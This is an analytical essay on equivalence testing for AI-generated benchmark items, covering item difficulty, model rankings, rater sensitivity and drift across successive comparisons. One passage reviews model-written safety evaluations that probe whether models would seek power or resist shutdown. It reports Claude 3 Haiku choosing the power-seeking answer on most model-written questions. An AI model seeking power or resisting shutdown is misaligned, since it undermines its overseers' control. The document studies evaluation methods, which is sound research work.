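All five models scored higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones, by an average of 21 points on DROP and 7 on CondaQA, so items that experts rate as equally valid can differ a lot in difficulty. The generated CondaQA questions were also shorter, averaging 18 words rather than 27. But length alone is a poor guide to difficulty, since GPT-4.1 mini's easy questions were unusually long.

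Most of the 21-point gap on DROP may come from the choice of human-written questions. The comparison used only questions for which a particular kind of edit already existed, and these turned out to be unusually hard. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 other DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. On larger sets of original questions, o3-mini scored 84.3 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 70.9, which reduces their gaps from 17 and 24 points to about 7 and 4. Gill and colleagues checked that their scoring was working properly and could not fully explain why the questions in the comparison were harder. CondaQA did not have this problem with its choice of questions, so its smaller gap is better evidence.

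The human-written and generated sets rank all five models identically on DROP, but on CondaQA six of the ten pairs of models change order, and GPT-4o moves from last place to first. When models are scored on whether they answer a question correctly for all four versions of its passage, Llama 3.3 70B drops from first to last, and its score falls from 51.2 to 36.4. Gill and colleagues conclude that generated benchmarks cannot reliably replace human-written ones, even for comparing models.

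Fifty-nine questions are too few to support so strong a conclusion. With that many, a score of 80% has a standard error of about five points, and the scores on the generated CondaQA items span only eight points. Another 59 questions could easily produce a different order. The study gives developers good reason not to assume the ranking will carry over, but it is weak evidence about how often the ranking changes.

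The generator is also a GPT-4 Turbo version from April 2024, well behind current models. Newer models may write harder questions, and developers can explicitly ask for them. *AutoBencher* (Li, Kaiyom and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 to search for topics on which models scored badly and ranked in an unexpected order. On the resulting history questions, Gemini Pro scored 28% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 51%, although their MMLU history scores were almost the same (84% and 82%).

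Li and colleagues also checked whether the new rankings came from the topics or from how the model wrote questions. They gave the topics to crowdworkers, who wrote their own questions with access to Wikipedia. They measured novelty, which is one minus the rank correlation between the models' actual scores and the scores predicted from older benchmarks.

| Subject | MMLU | GPT-4's questions | Crowdworkers' questions on the same topics |
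|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| Science | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| History | 0.05 | 0.39 | 0.17 |

In science, the new order also appeared when people wrote the questions, and in economics it mostly did, so the topic was responsible. In history, about two-thirds of the increase disappeared. Comparing a generated set with a human-written set on different topics cannot separate the effect of the topic from the effect of who wrote the questions, which is another reason to give both sources the same blueprint.

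Faulty items can change the gaps between models' scores without changing the models' order. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) checked samples from 12 Icelandic benchmarks. In the sample from a benchmark that Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote from Wikipedia, more than half of the question-and-answer pairs had errors. The sample from another, which GPT-4o wrote and people corrected, was much better. The study does not compare models' scores, so it neither confirms nor contradicts Gill and colleagues. Suppose 20% of the answer keys in a four-option test are wrong and models choose evenly among the wrong options when they make a mistake. A model that should score 90% will score about 73%, and one that should score 70% will score 58%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to 15, but the order doesn't change and the scores with and without the wrong keys are perfectly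 correlated.

### Testing the gaps between models

An equivalence test for gaps starts with each model's difference D = G − H, where G is its score on the generated items and H is its score on the human-written ones. The average of D over all the models is their shared shift in difficulty. Subtracting that average from a model's D leaves a remainder, which is how much better or worse the model did on the generated items than the shared shift would predict.

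| Model | DROP difference | DROP remainder | CondaQA difference | CondaQA remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.5 | 1.7 | 3.0 | −3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.1 | 2.3 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| o3-mini | 16.6 | −4.2 | 10.7 | 3.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24.1 | 3.3 | 0.4 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 17.9 | −2.9 | 5.6 | −1.2 |
| Average | 20.8 | 0 | 6.8 | 0 |

The change in the gap between two models is the difference between their remainders. On CondaQA, GPT-4o gained 7.5 − (−6.4) = 13.9 points on Llama 3.3 70B, enough to reverse Llama's 11-point lead. DROP's average shift was three times as large, but no gap changed by more than 7.5 points and no pair changed order. The average shift is therefore a poor guide to whether the gaps will hold. Researchers should still report it, because anyone comparing new scores with old ones needs it. A claim that the scores themselves match requires a test on D for each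 model.

The margin should apply to the change in a gap, like the 1.5 points in the earlier example of a company choosing between two models. The gap between two models passes if the 90% interval for the difference between their remainders lies inside the margins.

To calculate the interval, an investigator can bootstrap the items (or whole passages, if several items share one) and recalculate all the remainders each time. Each resample must use the same items for every model, because hard items lower every model's score and most of that effect cancels out in the gaps between models. If the claim covers every pair of models, every pair has to pass. This requires no correction for multiple tests, for the same reason that TOST requires none, but passing becomes harder as the number of models grows.

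Showing that a small gap between two models is the same on AI-written and human-written items takes many items. Suppose two models have similar scores, and exactly one of them is right on 20% of the items. With n items in each pool, the standard error of the change in their gap is about √(0.2/n + 0.2/n). With 274 items per pool, that is 3.8 points, so the pair could not pass an equivalence test with a margin below about 6 points. Even if the true change were zero, a test with a 3-point margin would need about 3,800 items per pool to have 80% power.

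An investigator can also check whether the remainders vary more than they would by chance. Their standard deviation on CondaQA is 5.7 points. If each set had about 60 items, and half the variance in answers came from difficulty that all the models share, item sampling alone would give a standard deviation of about 5.4 points. The change in ranking could therefore be mostly noise, but with five models and so few items, there could also be a real effect of several points.

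Remainders are hard to interpret when some scores are close to 100%. A model that scores 90% can gain at most ten points from easier questions, so it will have a negative remainder even if the items are easier for all models to the same degree. On DROP, o3-mini had the smallest gain in percentage points. On the log-odds scale, which has no ceiling, its gain was as large as GPT-4o's and larger than the others'. An investigator who expects a large shift should plan to use the log-odds scale and set the margin on it too.

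### Testing the order

A test of ranking also needs the right null hypothesis. *YourBench* gives a p-value below 0.0001 for its rank correlation, but this is for the null hypothesis that the two rankings are unrelated. Hardly anyone would expect them to be unrelated, since larger and newer models tend to do better on both sets of items. A useful test would check whether the generated items rank the models about as well as additional human-written items would.

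The investigator can split the human-written items at random into two halves and rank the models on each. The correlation between the two rankings is the baseline for how closely two sets of human-written items agree on the order of the models. The investigator then draws a sample of generated items the same size as one half and correlates its ranking with the ranking from one human half. The sizes have to match because a short test ranks models less reliably than a long one. Repeating this over many random splits and averaging the results reduces the effect of any one split. If several people wrote the human-written items, it's better to put different authors in each half, since the generated items also come from a different author than the human-written ones.

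The baseline also accounts for how widely the models' scores vary, because both comparisons use the same models. Among close competitors, two halves of the human-written items might correlate at only 0.6, so requiring 0.9 from the generated items would be unfair. With a very wide range of models, the halves might correlate at 0.99, and 0.96 would then be a noticeable loss. The natural choice is a non-inferiority test, which requires the drop from the human-to-human correlation to the human-to-generated one to be smaller than a margin set in advance.

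*SHELF* (Bommarito, 2026) reports a comparison much like this one and presents it partly as a response to Gill and colleagues' warning. The SHELF dataset consists of 62,899 documents that language models wrote on specified subjects. The paper mainly tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, so the results may not carry over to chat models answering questions. Bommarito ranked 24 embedding models on sorting texts into 21 library subject classes, using SHELF and two human-written collections, passages from Project Gutenberg books and library catalogue records. The last column, calculated from a second rank statistic in the paper, gives the number of pairs of models, out of 276, that changed order.

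| Collections compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval | Pairs that changed order |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHELF and Gutenberg | 0.87 | 0.61 to 0.98 | 33 |
| SHELF and catalogue records | 0.77 | 0.43 to 0.96 | 49 |
| Gutenberg and catalogue records | 0.96 | 0.86 to 0.99 | 22 |

The generated documents preserved most of the order, but agreed less with each human-written collection than those two collections agreed with each other. Bommarito notes that the intervals overlap, so the data do not establish that the difference is real. They also do not establish that it is negligible. A better analysis would resample the models and recalculate the difference between the two correlations each time, to get an interval for the difference itself.

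Counting the pairs of models that reverse order is often easier to interpret than a correlation. A reversal matters little if the two models were nearly tied on the human-written items, so an investigator can decide in advance to count only pairs whose gap on those items is clearly larger than its sampling error.

Bommarito did set a rule for agreement before running three of the four subject tasks. Each rank correlation had to be at least 0.6, and the lower end of its 95% interval had to be above zero. At least three of the four tasks had to meet this standard against both human-written collections. All eight comparisons met it. Fixing the rule in advance is good practice, but a lower end above zero only rules out a correlation of zero or less. If the whole interval had to lie above 0.6, two of the eight comparisons would have failed.

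SHELF also shows how the choice of models affects a correlation. Two SHELF tasks had a rank correlation of 0.45 in an early comparison using nine mostly cheap, small models, and 0.82 with the full panel of 24. When Bommarito removed three weak models from the comparison with catalogue records, the correlation for classification fell from 0.77 to 0.66. Reports of rank agreement should therefore give the result for the strongest models separately, because people are usually choosing between those.

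The scores differed. A simple word-based classifier trained and tested on SHELF scored 0.88 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.51 on Gutenberg and 0.56 on the catalogue records. One reason is that SHELF documents contain the name of their own subject class about three times as often as Gutenberg passages of the same length. Deleting such giveaway words lowered the average score by three points but hardly changed the models' ranking. A benchmark like this can help people choose a model but still badly overstate how well that model will do on real documents.

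### A model's advantage on its own items

A model may score higher on items it wrote than its ability would justify. It is likely to ask about facts it can recall correctly and to phrase questions in ways it handles well. If it also writes the answer key, its mistakes can be marked correct, because it may put a wrong answer in the key and give the same answer when tested. Other models from the same company may share part of this advantage.

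Li and colleagues looked for this effect and found little sign of it. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-4 Turbo on questions that GPT-4 had written, and the order of the GPT and Claude models stayed the same when Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the questions instead. But rankings can miss the effect, because a model can gain several points without overtaking another. In their published science scores, Claude 3 Opus led GPT-4 Turbo by 12 points on MMLU but tied with it on GPT-4's questions. GPT-4 Turbo also gained about two points on Claude 3 Opus in history and one in economics. These changes are in the direction expected if GPT-4's questions favor GPT-4 Turbo, but the topics also changed and GPT-4 graded the answers, so the cause is unclear.

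The remainder procedure can measure a self-advantage if the investigator calculates the average shift from unrelated models only, because including the generator and its relatives would hide part of the effect. In Gill and colleagues' data, the unrelated models, Llama and Qwen, gained an average of 21.0 points on DROP and 3.0 on CondaQA. The generator, GPT-4 Turbo, gained 22.5 and 3.0, so its estimated advantage is 1.5 points on DROP and zero on CondaQA. However, its relatives GPT-4o and o3-mini gained about 11 and 8 points more than the unrelated models on CondaQA. Two unrelated models and around 60 items are too few to establish an advantage or rule one out. Crowdworkers supplied the answers in this study, so the generator could not have gained points by repeating its own errors.

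Bommarito had four language models classify SHELF documents and compared each model's accuracy on documents written by models in its own family with its accuracy on the rest. The differences ranged from −5.3 to +2.7 percentage points, with two close to zero, and showed no consistent own-family advantage. A developer who wants to claim that any such advantage is negligible should still set a margin and test against it.

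When there are no human-written items to compare against, two models can each write a set of items and answer both sets. Suppose model A scores 80% on its own items and 70% on B's, while model B scores 74% on A's items and 70% on its own. Both models do better on A's items, A by ten points and B by four, so four of A's ten points suggest that A's items are easier. The remaining six are the two models' self-advantages added together, and this design cannot separate them. Adding more writers or a human-written set makes it possible to estimate each self-advantage.

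The simplest protection is to leave the generator and related models out of the ranking, but developers often want to include them. Developers can instead combine items from several companies' models and have people check the answer keys. If one generator writes a fifth of the items and has a six-point advantage on them, its overall score rises by only 1.2 points. That is tolerable when models are ten points apart, but it would use up most of a 1.5-point margin.

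## Ratings, multiple criteria and tests that cannot detect bad items

Many developers ask experts, crowdworkers or language models to rate their items instead of giving the items to test-takers. They then compare the average ratings of the AI-written and human-written items. This is cheaper, but if the raters would give bad items the same marks as good ones, the averages will match whatever the items are like. Changing the equivalence margin or the sample size cannot fix this.

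### Assay sensitivity

Drug regulators say such a study lacks assay sensitivity. FDA's *E 10 Choice of Control Group and Related Issues in Clinical Trials* (2001), the American edition of an ICH guideline, defines assay sensitivity as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. Suppose a trial compares a new headache pill with an established one in patients whose headaches would have gone away within an hour without treatment. Nearly everyone recovers in both groups, so the new pill passes an equivalence test even if it has no effect. Enrolling more patients only narrows the confidence interval around a difference that was bound to be near zero.

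A lack of assay sensitivity is less of a risk in a trial that aims to show a difference, because the trial will fail and the company will not get its drug approved. In an equivalence trial, the same defect produces a pass. FDA lists errors that can hide a difference, including patients who do not take the drug, patients who do not have the disease, and doctors who tend to record an improvement because they know that everyone is getting an active treatment. Similarly, a reviewer who knows that every benchmark item has already passed a quality check may stop looking for mistakes.

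Researchers can argue for assay sensitivity from past trials. If similar trials regularly found the established drug better than a placebo, and the new trial followed the same methods, the new trial could probably have detected an ineffective drug. This argument fails for some conditions, such as depression. Antidepressants beat a placebo in many trials but not in many others, so equivalence to an established antidepressant may not show that a new drug works.

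The other solution is to add a placebo group to the trial. If the established drug beats the placebo, the trial can detect an ineffective treatment, so a match between the two drugs is evidence that the new one works.

### How ratings can hide bad items

In an invented example, two pools of 1,000 items each have wrong answer keys, in 2% of items in the human-written pool and 10% in the AI-written pool. A language model rates the correctness of every key from 1 to 5, but detects only one wrong key in ten. It gives those items a 1 and all others a 5. The average rating is 4.99 for the human-written pool and 4.96 for the AI-written pool, a difference of about 0.10 standard deviations. The 90% confidence interval runs from 0.03 to 0.18, so the pools pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations. If the model had detected every wrong key, the difference would have been 0.34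 standard deviations and the pools would have failed.

Averages near the top of a scale therefore raise the question of what would have to be wrong with an item for it to get a low mark. A scale with no rating above "good" also can't separate good items from excellent ones.

Inattentive raters can make pools of different quality pass an equivalence test. Suppose attentive raters would give the human-written items an average of 4.0 and the AI-written ones 3.8, with a standard deviation of 0.7. With 1,000 items per pool, the gap is 0.29 standard deviations and the pools fail the test at a margin of 0.2. Now suppose half the ratings are random marks from 1 to 5. The gap shrinks to 0.1 points and the standard deviation grows to about 1.2, so the gap is only 0.08 standard deviations. The confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 0.16, which is within the margin, so the pools pass.

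As with careless students, random noise normally makes an equivalence test harder to pass. Expressing the margin in standard deviations removes that protection, because noise widens the margin too. If the investigator had fixed the margin beforehand at 0.14 points (0.2 times the attentive raters' standard deviation), the noisy ratings would have failed the test because their interval extended to 0.19 points.

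Even careful raters may miss what matters to test-takers. In a study by Gill and colleagues, experts judged generated and human-written reading questions to be about equally valid, but language models scored higher on the generated ones.

Raters can approve of test items that have serious defects, as an early set of model-written safety evaluations shows. In 2022 Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had language models write multiple-choice questions about whether a model would do things such as seek power or resist being shut down. Crowdworkers largely approved of the questions they checked. A 2024 review examined about 24,500 of the project's questions, roughly a third of them human-written, in 16 categories. Some model-written answer options came with labels such as "PICK THIS". Some entries had no question, some questions appeared more than ten times, and the whole answer key was inverted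 in the power-seeking and wealth-seeking categories.

The models also answered the two kinds of question differently. Claude 3 Haiku chose the power-seeking answer on 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones. An inverted answer key in one set could alone produce most of this gap, since correcting the key would turn 88% into 12%. Across all 16 categories, the gap averaged 23 percentage points for Claude 3 Haiku and 14 for GPT-3.5. Yet when the reviewers had GPT-4o mini grade the questions out of ten, the model-written ones averaged 8.1 and the human-written ones 7.2.

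The reviewers took those grades partly as a sign that the human-written questions were not a gold standard, and they also found faults in those questions. With newer models, they reduced the gap in responses to two or three points, but only after telling the models which topics the human writers had covered. So the original faults are weak evidence about what current models write, but good evidence that approval ratings can miss serious errors.

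### When model judges prefer generated items

Rankings avoid the crowding at the top of a rating scale, because the judge has to put something last. *CHIMERA* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used rankings to assess a set of 9,225 problems that GPT-5 wrote for training other models. It compared 200 mathematics and physics problems from this set with 200 from Humanity's Last Exam (a benchmark of very hard human-written questions) and 200 newly written by Gemini 3 Pro. Two other models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, ranked groups of three problems, one from each source, with the sources hidden. First place earned 3 points and last place 1.

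| Judge | Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 1.14 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.30 | 2.53 | 2.18 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that the judges found the generated problems "comparable to human-curated problems" in clarity, well-posedness and depth of reasoning, but the judges ranked the generated problems much higher. Comparable sources would each average about 2. The human-written problems averaged 1.14 with o4-mini, which means it ranked them last at least 86% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked them last at least 70% of the time. On these rankings, the generated problems would have failed an equivalence test at any reasonable margin.

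It is harder to say whether they really were better. GPT-5's problems entered the dataset only if both GPT-5 and o4-mini had accepted them as clear and correctly answered, so o4-mini was judging problems it had already approved. That can't fully explain the ranking, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had no part in the filtering and gave the same order. The judges may rank problems higher when they are phrased the way language models phrase them. They may also have missed wrong answers, which a ranking of overall quality does not rule out. Zhu and colleagues warn that automated judges can share the generators' biases and miss subtle flaws, and they did not run a large human evaluation.

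Their best evidence for the problems' quality comes from a training experiment, not the rankings. A small model trained on the dataset averaged 2.5 points higher across seven benchmarks than the same model trained on an equally large sample from an existing dataset. A single model wrote the solutions for both training sets. This result supports using the problems for training, but it is little evidence of whether they could replace the human-written exam, where a wrong answer key or a shift in difficulty directly affects the scores.

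### Planting flaws

An item study can include items with known flaws as its equivalent of a placebo group. Drug regulation has a similar method for side effects. FDA says a trial meant to show that a drug does not cause a particular side effect should ordinarily include a third treatment that is known to cause it. Otherwise, similar rates in the drug and placebo groups might only mean that the trial failed to detect the side effect.

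An investigator might start with 120 sound items, change the key to a wrong answer in 60 of them, and mix all 120 with the pools under comparison. The raters should not know which items were altered, and none should see both versions of an item. Before looking at the ratings, the investigator sets a requirement for the study, for example that the 90% interval for the detection rate lies above 80%. If the raters catch 54 of the 60 wrong keys, the interval runs from about 82% to 95% and the study meets the requirement. If they catch only 30, similar ratings of key correctness for the two pools should count as very weak evidence that the keys are equally accurate.

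The other 60 items are there because a rater who rejects everything would also catch every planted flaw. If raters catch a share s of the flawed items and wrongly reject a share f of the sound ones, then

observed difference in rejection rates = (s − f) × true difference in flaw rates

In the example with 2% and 10% wrong keys, s was 0.1 and f was zero, so a true difference of eight percentage points appeared as 0.8 points. A two-point margin on the true difference would have corresponded to a 0.2-point margin on the observed one. Dividing the observed difference by (s − f) corrects the estimate but increases its standard error by the same factor, and the investigator also has to add the uncertainty in s and f.

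The correction assumes that raters are equally good at spotting flaws in both pools. That is doubtful when a model judges its own items, because it may miss the errors it tends to make. Planted flaws should therefore resemble real ones. Planting misspelled words would show only whether raters notice misspellings. A better source of flaws is a careful human audit of earlier output from the same generator, which supplies mistakes that actually got through. The investigator also needs to plant each kind of flaw they claim to measure, such as ambiguous questions, giveaway options and questions on the wrong topic, because raters who notice one kind may miss another.

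Planting too many flaws can make raters more vigilant than usual, which leads the study to overstate how many they normally catch. Testing the same raters or model judge separately avoids this, much as regulators rely on past trials. But the results apply only to those raters or that model judge, with the same prompt and the same kind of item.

The method also works for studies with test-takers. If an exam study cannot detect that a deliberately miskeyed set of items discriminates worse than a sound set, its results cannot support the claim that the AI-written items discriminate as well as the experts' items.

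### An equivalence test with 24 criteria

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (An, 2026) applied TOST to the claim that AI-written items match human-written ones. The human-written items were multiple-choice mathematics questions from the official SAT question bank. Software matched each question to a related passage in a free textbook. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 nano then each used the passage to write a new question with the same topic, skill, difficulty label and cognitive level as the original. This gave three sets of about 1,000 questions. The same two models rated every question from 1 to 5 on 24 criteria, without being told its origin. The project took one researcher ten days and cost $62 in model and text-recognition fees.

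The margin was 0.2 standard deviations. An counted a criterion as equivalent only if all three pairs of sets passed: Gemini's questions against the SAT's, GPT's against the SAT's, and Gemini's against GPT's. One analysis paired each generated question with its SAT original, and the other compared the whole sets. Depending on the judge and the analysis, between 9 and 12 of the 24 criteria passed. Eight passed every time and ten never did. An concludes that the generated questions are not fully comparable to the SAT's, with persistent gaps in skill depth, cognitive engagement and difficulty calibration.

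This is a much better design than looking for a non-significant difference, and the large sets give narrow intervals. But the verdicts are easy to misread. The table gives some average ratings, the Gemini judge's first and the GPT judge's second.

| Criterion | SAT | Gemini-written | GPT-written | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer key | 4.98 / 4.95 | 4.94 / 4.94 | 4.94 / 4.95 | Equivalent |
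| Skill depth | 4.18 / 3.22 | 4.37 / 3.37 | 4.19 / 3.32 | Not equivalent |
| Plausible wrong options | 4.38 / 3.97 | 4.60 / 4.16 | 4.49 / 4.22 | Not equivalent |
| Tests the stated skill | 4.83 / 4.88 | 4.69 / 4.79 | 4.57 / 4.71 | Not equivalent |
| No invented content | 4.18 / 5.00 | 4.90 / 4.99 | 4.88 / 4.99 | Equivalent for the GPT judge only |

Both judges rated the generated questions as deeper than the SAT questions, so the "gap" in skill depth does not mean that the generated questions were shallower. Of the ten criteria that never passed, only two had lower scores for the generated questions throughout: testing the stated skill and testing that skill alone. On five others, both judges scored the generated questions at least as high as the SAT questions, and on the remaining three the results were mixed.

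A higher rating is better on every criterion, so a non-inferiority test would have suited the claim. In the whole-set analysis, the 90% intervals extend only about 0.07 standard deviations either side of the observed difference, so any criterion on which both generated sets scored at least as high as the SAT would pass. Counting these and the criteria that passed TOST, at least 18 of 24 would pass with the Gemini judge and at least 20 with the GPT judge, compared with 11 and 9 under TOST.

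Because all three pairs must pass, a criterion can also fail when the two generated sets differ from each other, even if both match the SAT. This happened when An grouped the criteria into six categories. In the difficulty and cognitive calibration category, the Gemini judge put Gemini's questions 0.13 standard deviations above the SAT's and GPT's 0.11 below. With 986 matched questions, each interval extends about 0.05 either way, so each generated set passes against the SAT, but the category failed because the generated sets were 0.21 apart. By the same calculation, three of the seven category failures in the matched analysis occurred only because the generated sets differed from each other. The rule suits a claim that the three sources are interchangeable, but not a claim that one model's questions match the SAT's.

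The matched analysis was also more lenient. Its verdicts are consistent with a margin of 0.2 standard deviations of the difference between paired ratings. When paired ratings are nearly uncorrelated, that standard deviation is about 40% larger than that of the ratings themselves. This makes the margin wider, which may be why slightly more criteria passed.

None of this shows that the generated questions were as good as the SAT's, because it is unclear what the judges could detect. Up to 93% of the individual ratings in a set were 5s. For answer-key correctness, the Gemini judge's averages were 4.98 and 4.94. If it had given every wrong key a 1, those averages would correspond to 0.5% and 1.5% wrong keys. The criterion passed even though one rate is three times the other. The real rates could also be much higher if the judge missed most errors.

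The study accidentally tests the judges. Some SAT questions refer to a graph or table that was lost when software extracted the text. A filter removed many of these incomplete questions, but apparently not all. The Gemini judge seems to have treated references to the missing figures as invented content, and gave the SAT questions only 4.18 on that criterion, as if about a fifth of them had received the lowest mark. The GPT judge gave them 5.00, though it may have deducted something for clarity instead, where it rated the SAT questions slightly lower than the generated ones. Only the GPT judge's ratings on invented content passed the equivalence test, and those ratings did not reflect the missing figures.

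The lost figures also made the SAT questions look worse than they are, which made the generated questions look better by comparison. The Gemini judge's overall average was 4.80 for the SAT questions and 4.89 and 4.82 for the generated sets.

Each judge had also written one of the question sets. The Gemini judge rated Gemini's questions 0.07 points higher than GPT's, while the GPT judge rated them only 0.02 points higher. The two judges' preferences for their own questions therefore add up to only about 0.05 points. This comparison can't reveal a preference that both models share, such as favoring model-written text in general. A language model also helped write the rating criteria. An recommends adding human raters and giving the questions to students, whose answers would show whether the difficulty labels are right.

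### Requiring several criteria at once

Claims about item quality usually involve several properties, so an investigator who tests all of them needs a rule for combining the results. The simplest rule is to require every criterion to pass. Each test can then stay at the 5% level without correction, for the same reason that the two tests in TOST can.

Statisticians call this an intersection-union test, and Berger and Hsu used it for drug comparisons in 1996. Berger and Senn (2014), in *Roger Berger on Stephen Senn’s “Blood Simple” with a response by Senn*, distinguish it from the union-intersection test, in which the individual tests need stricter levels. The union-intersection test applies when one pass out of many is enough for the claim. If a developer tested 24 independent criteria that all differed by exactly the margin, the chance of at least one passing at the 5% level would be 1 −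 0.95²⁴, or 71%.

Requiring every criterion to pass reduces power. If five independent tests each have 80% power, all five pass only 0.8⁵ = 33% of the time. With 24 tests, this falls to 0.5%. The loss is smaller when the criteria are positively correlated, as ratings by one judge often are, and disappears if they always pass or fail together.

An investigator can make up for the lost power with more items. Suppose 274 items per pool give 80% power for one criterion when there is no true difference. For an 80% chance that all five criteria pass, each test needs 95.6% power, which takes about 430 items per pool. With 24 criteria, each test needs 99.1% power, which takes about 580 items per pool. These increases are modest, but they assume no true difference on any criterion.

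Low power does not explain why An never found all 24 criteria equivalent. With sets of about 1,000 questions and no true differences, all 24 would have passed the equivalence test at least 75% of the time.

An also set a looser standard, "practical similarity", which requires at least 19 of the 24 criteria to pass. This rule is much easier to satisfy. With 80% power on each of 24 independent criteria, at least 19 will pass about 66% of the time. But the rule no longer limits the error rate to 5%. Suppose six criteria differ by exactly the margin and the other 18 are certain to pass. Only 18 criteria match, so the claim that at least 19 do is false. The claim will still succeed if any of the six passes by mistake, which happens 1 − 0.95⁶ = 26% of the time if the tests are independent. Testing each criterion at 0.05/6, or about 0.8%, brings the error rate back to 5% or less.

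Even with that correction, the rule allows any five criteria to fail, including the correctness of the key, the uniqueness of the right answer and three others that an exam can't do without. The result also depends on how finely the rubric divides each property. An's rubric has separate criteria for whether the stated domain matches the content and whether the domain label is reasonable. Splitting easy properties like these into more criteria would make 19 passes easier to reach without improving any item.

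It is better to name a few essential criteria in advance, require all of them to pass, and report intervals for the rest. For an exam, the essential criteria might be average difficulty, tested for equivalence, and discrimination and the rate of wrong answer keys, both tested for non-inferiority.

### Drift through successive comparisons

If a developer regenerates a benchmark every few months and compares each new pool with the last accepted one, the pools can move steadily away from the original even if each comparison is sound.

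In this invented chain, the equivalence margin is 0.05 and each new pool is easier than the previous one by 0.03.

| Pool | Average difficulty | Change from previous pool | Change from human-written pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.62 | | |
| First AI-written | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Second | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Third | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Fourth | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| Fifth | 0.77 | 0.03 | 0.15 |

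With 2,500 items per pool and a standard deviation of 0.20, each comparison passes about 97% of the time. By the fifth pool, the average student gets 15 more answers right on a 100-item exam. In the earlier example with a pass mark of 52, the failure rate would drop from 16% to below 1%. Five passes in a row guarantee only that the total change is below five times the margin, or 0.25.

If the changes were equally likely to go in either direction, they would partly cancel. Steps with a standard deviation of 0.03 would typically add up to about 0.07 after five pools, not 0.15. Steady drift is more likely if each generator receives examples from the previous pool, since it may then copy and exaggerate the same tendencies.

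Medical statisticians call this problem bio-creep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated chains of 11 trials. The first compared a drug with a placebo, and each of the other ten compared a new drug with an approved one. The new drug had to retain at least half of the approved drug's estimated effect. When each drug's effect stayed the same from trial to trial, between 0% and 6% of the chains led to approval of an essentially ineffective drug, depending on how good the new drugs tended to be.

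The rate rose to as much as 16.3% when patients responded less to the whole class of drugs with each successive trial. It reached 48% when the analysis also ignored the uncertainty in the approved drug's estimated effect. Chains were also more likely to go wrong if the first trial had overestimated its drug's effect by chance, because every later comparison depended on that estimate.

The low rates in the first set of simulations offer benchmark developers little reassurance, because the simulated researchers had two protections. They replaced the comparison drug only when a new one had a higher estimated effect against placebo, and they carried the uncertainty from the first trial through the whole chain. A developer who adopts every pool that passes and ignores the earlier comparisons has neither protection.

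The most direct remedy is to compare every new pool with the original human-written one. In the chain above, the second AI-written pool differs from the original by 0.06, so it would pass at most 5% of the time. The developer has to keep the human-written items private. If they leak into training data, models will score higher on them for reasons unrelated to difficulty, and a new pool that has become easier may appear to match. Human writers can replace the reference items periodically, using the same blueprint, but the developer needs to compare the new items with the old ones before the old ones leak.

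## Whether equivalence tests should govern these claims

Exam boards, journals and benchmark users could require an equivalence test before anyone calls AI-written items comparable to human-written ones, much as drug regulators require one for generic drugs. The case for such a rule is good if it covers only claims that the items match. The rule should not restrict use of the items, because a set of items can be useful without matching any other set.

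### What a rule would change

The developer who wants to report a match usually also chooses how many items to compare. The table shows how often a developer could report a match under two rules, assuming item difficulty has a standard deviation of 0.20 and the equivalence margin is 0.05.

| Items per pool | Pools match exactly: no significant difference | Pools match exactly: equivalence test passes | Pools differ by 0.05: no significant difference | Pools differ by 0.05: equivalence test passes |
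|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 95% | 0% | 76% | 0% |
| 200 | 95% | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| 400 | 95% | 94% | 6% | 5% |

Treating a non-significant difference as a match rewards small studies. Under an equivalence test, a developer whose pools match benefits from using more items, and one whose pools are five points apart gains nothing by using fewer.

The long record of equivalence tests in drug regulation is encouraging, but it only partly applies here. The FDA sets the margin, compares a quantity with a known link to the drug's effect, and can refuse approval. Nobody has those powers over item pools. A developer who can choose both the property tested and the margin can pass a test that is irrelevant to users, so a rule for item pools has to cover those choices too.

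### Arbitrary margins and lost information

Stating a margin lets readers see how large a difference a claim tolerates and object to it, though critics can fairly call margins arbitrary. The methods described earlier gave margins from one percentage point to more than 15 for the same two pools, and Campbell and Gustafson warn that a claim of equivalence is meaningless if the margin is too large. Leaving out the margin doesn't solve this problem. The St Andrews exam study concluded that AI-written questions "do not perform any differently", but its data support that only if a gap of 13 percentage points in difficulty is tolerable.

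Reporting only a pass or fail also discards information. With a margin of 0.05, a pool whose 90% interval ends at 0.049 passes and one whose interval ends at 0.051 fails, although the evidence is practically the same. Omar and colleagues, who test whether a language model can replace a human annotator, report a score alongside the pass or fail result so that users can also compare models that fail.

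Their results also illustrate another weakness of verdicts, that people can try again. They tested 18 models on 20 datasets, and the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations. With the best of five prompting techniques for each model, the number rose to 95. Better prompts probably explain much of the increase, but a model that should fail also gets five chances to pass. If the five tests were independent and each had a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one would be 23%. A developer who generates five item pools and reports the one that passes has the same advantage. The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of items and run the equivalence test on a new set.

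Many statisticians would prefer to report the interval without a verdict on equivalence. In *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, Krishnamachari (2026) advises engineers to report the size of an effect and its interval before the test result. Yet for claims that a new method is the same as a baseline, he asks for a margin declared before the experiment and a 95% interval that lies wholly inside it. In his example of a cheaper scheduling program, the interval for the change in average delay runs from −1.1% to +1.4%, within a margin of 2%.

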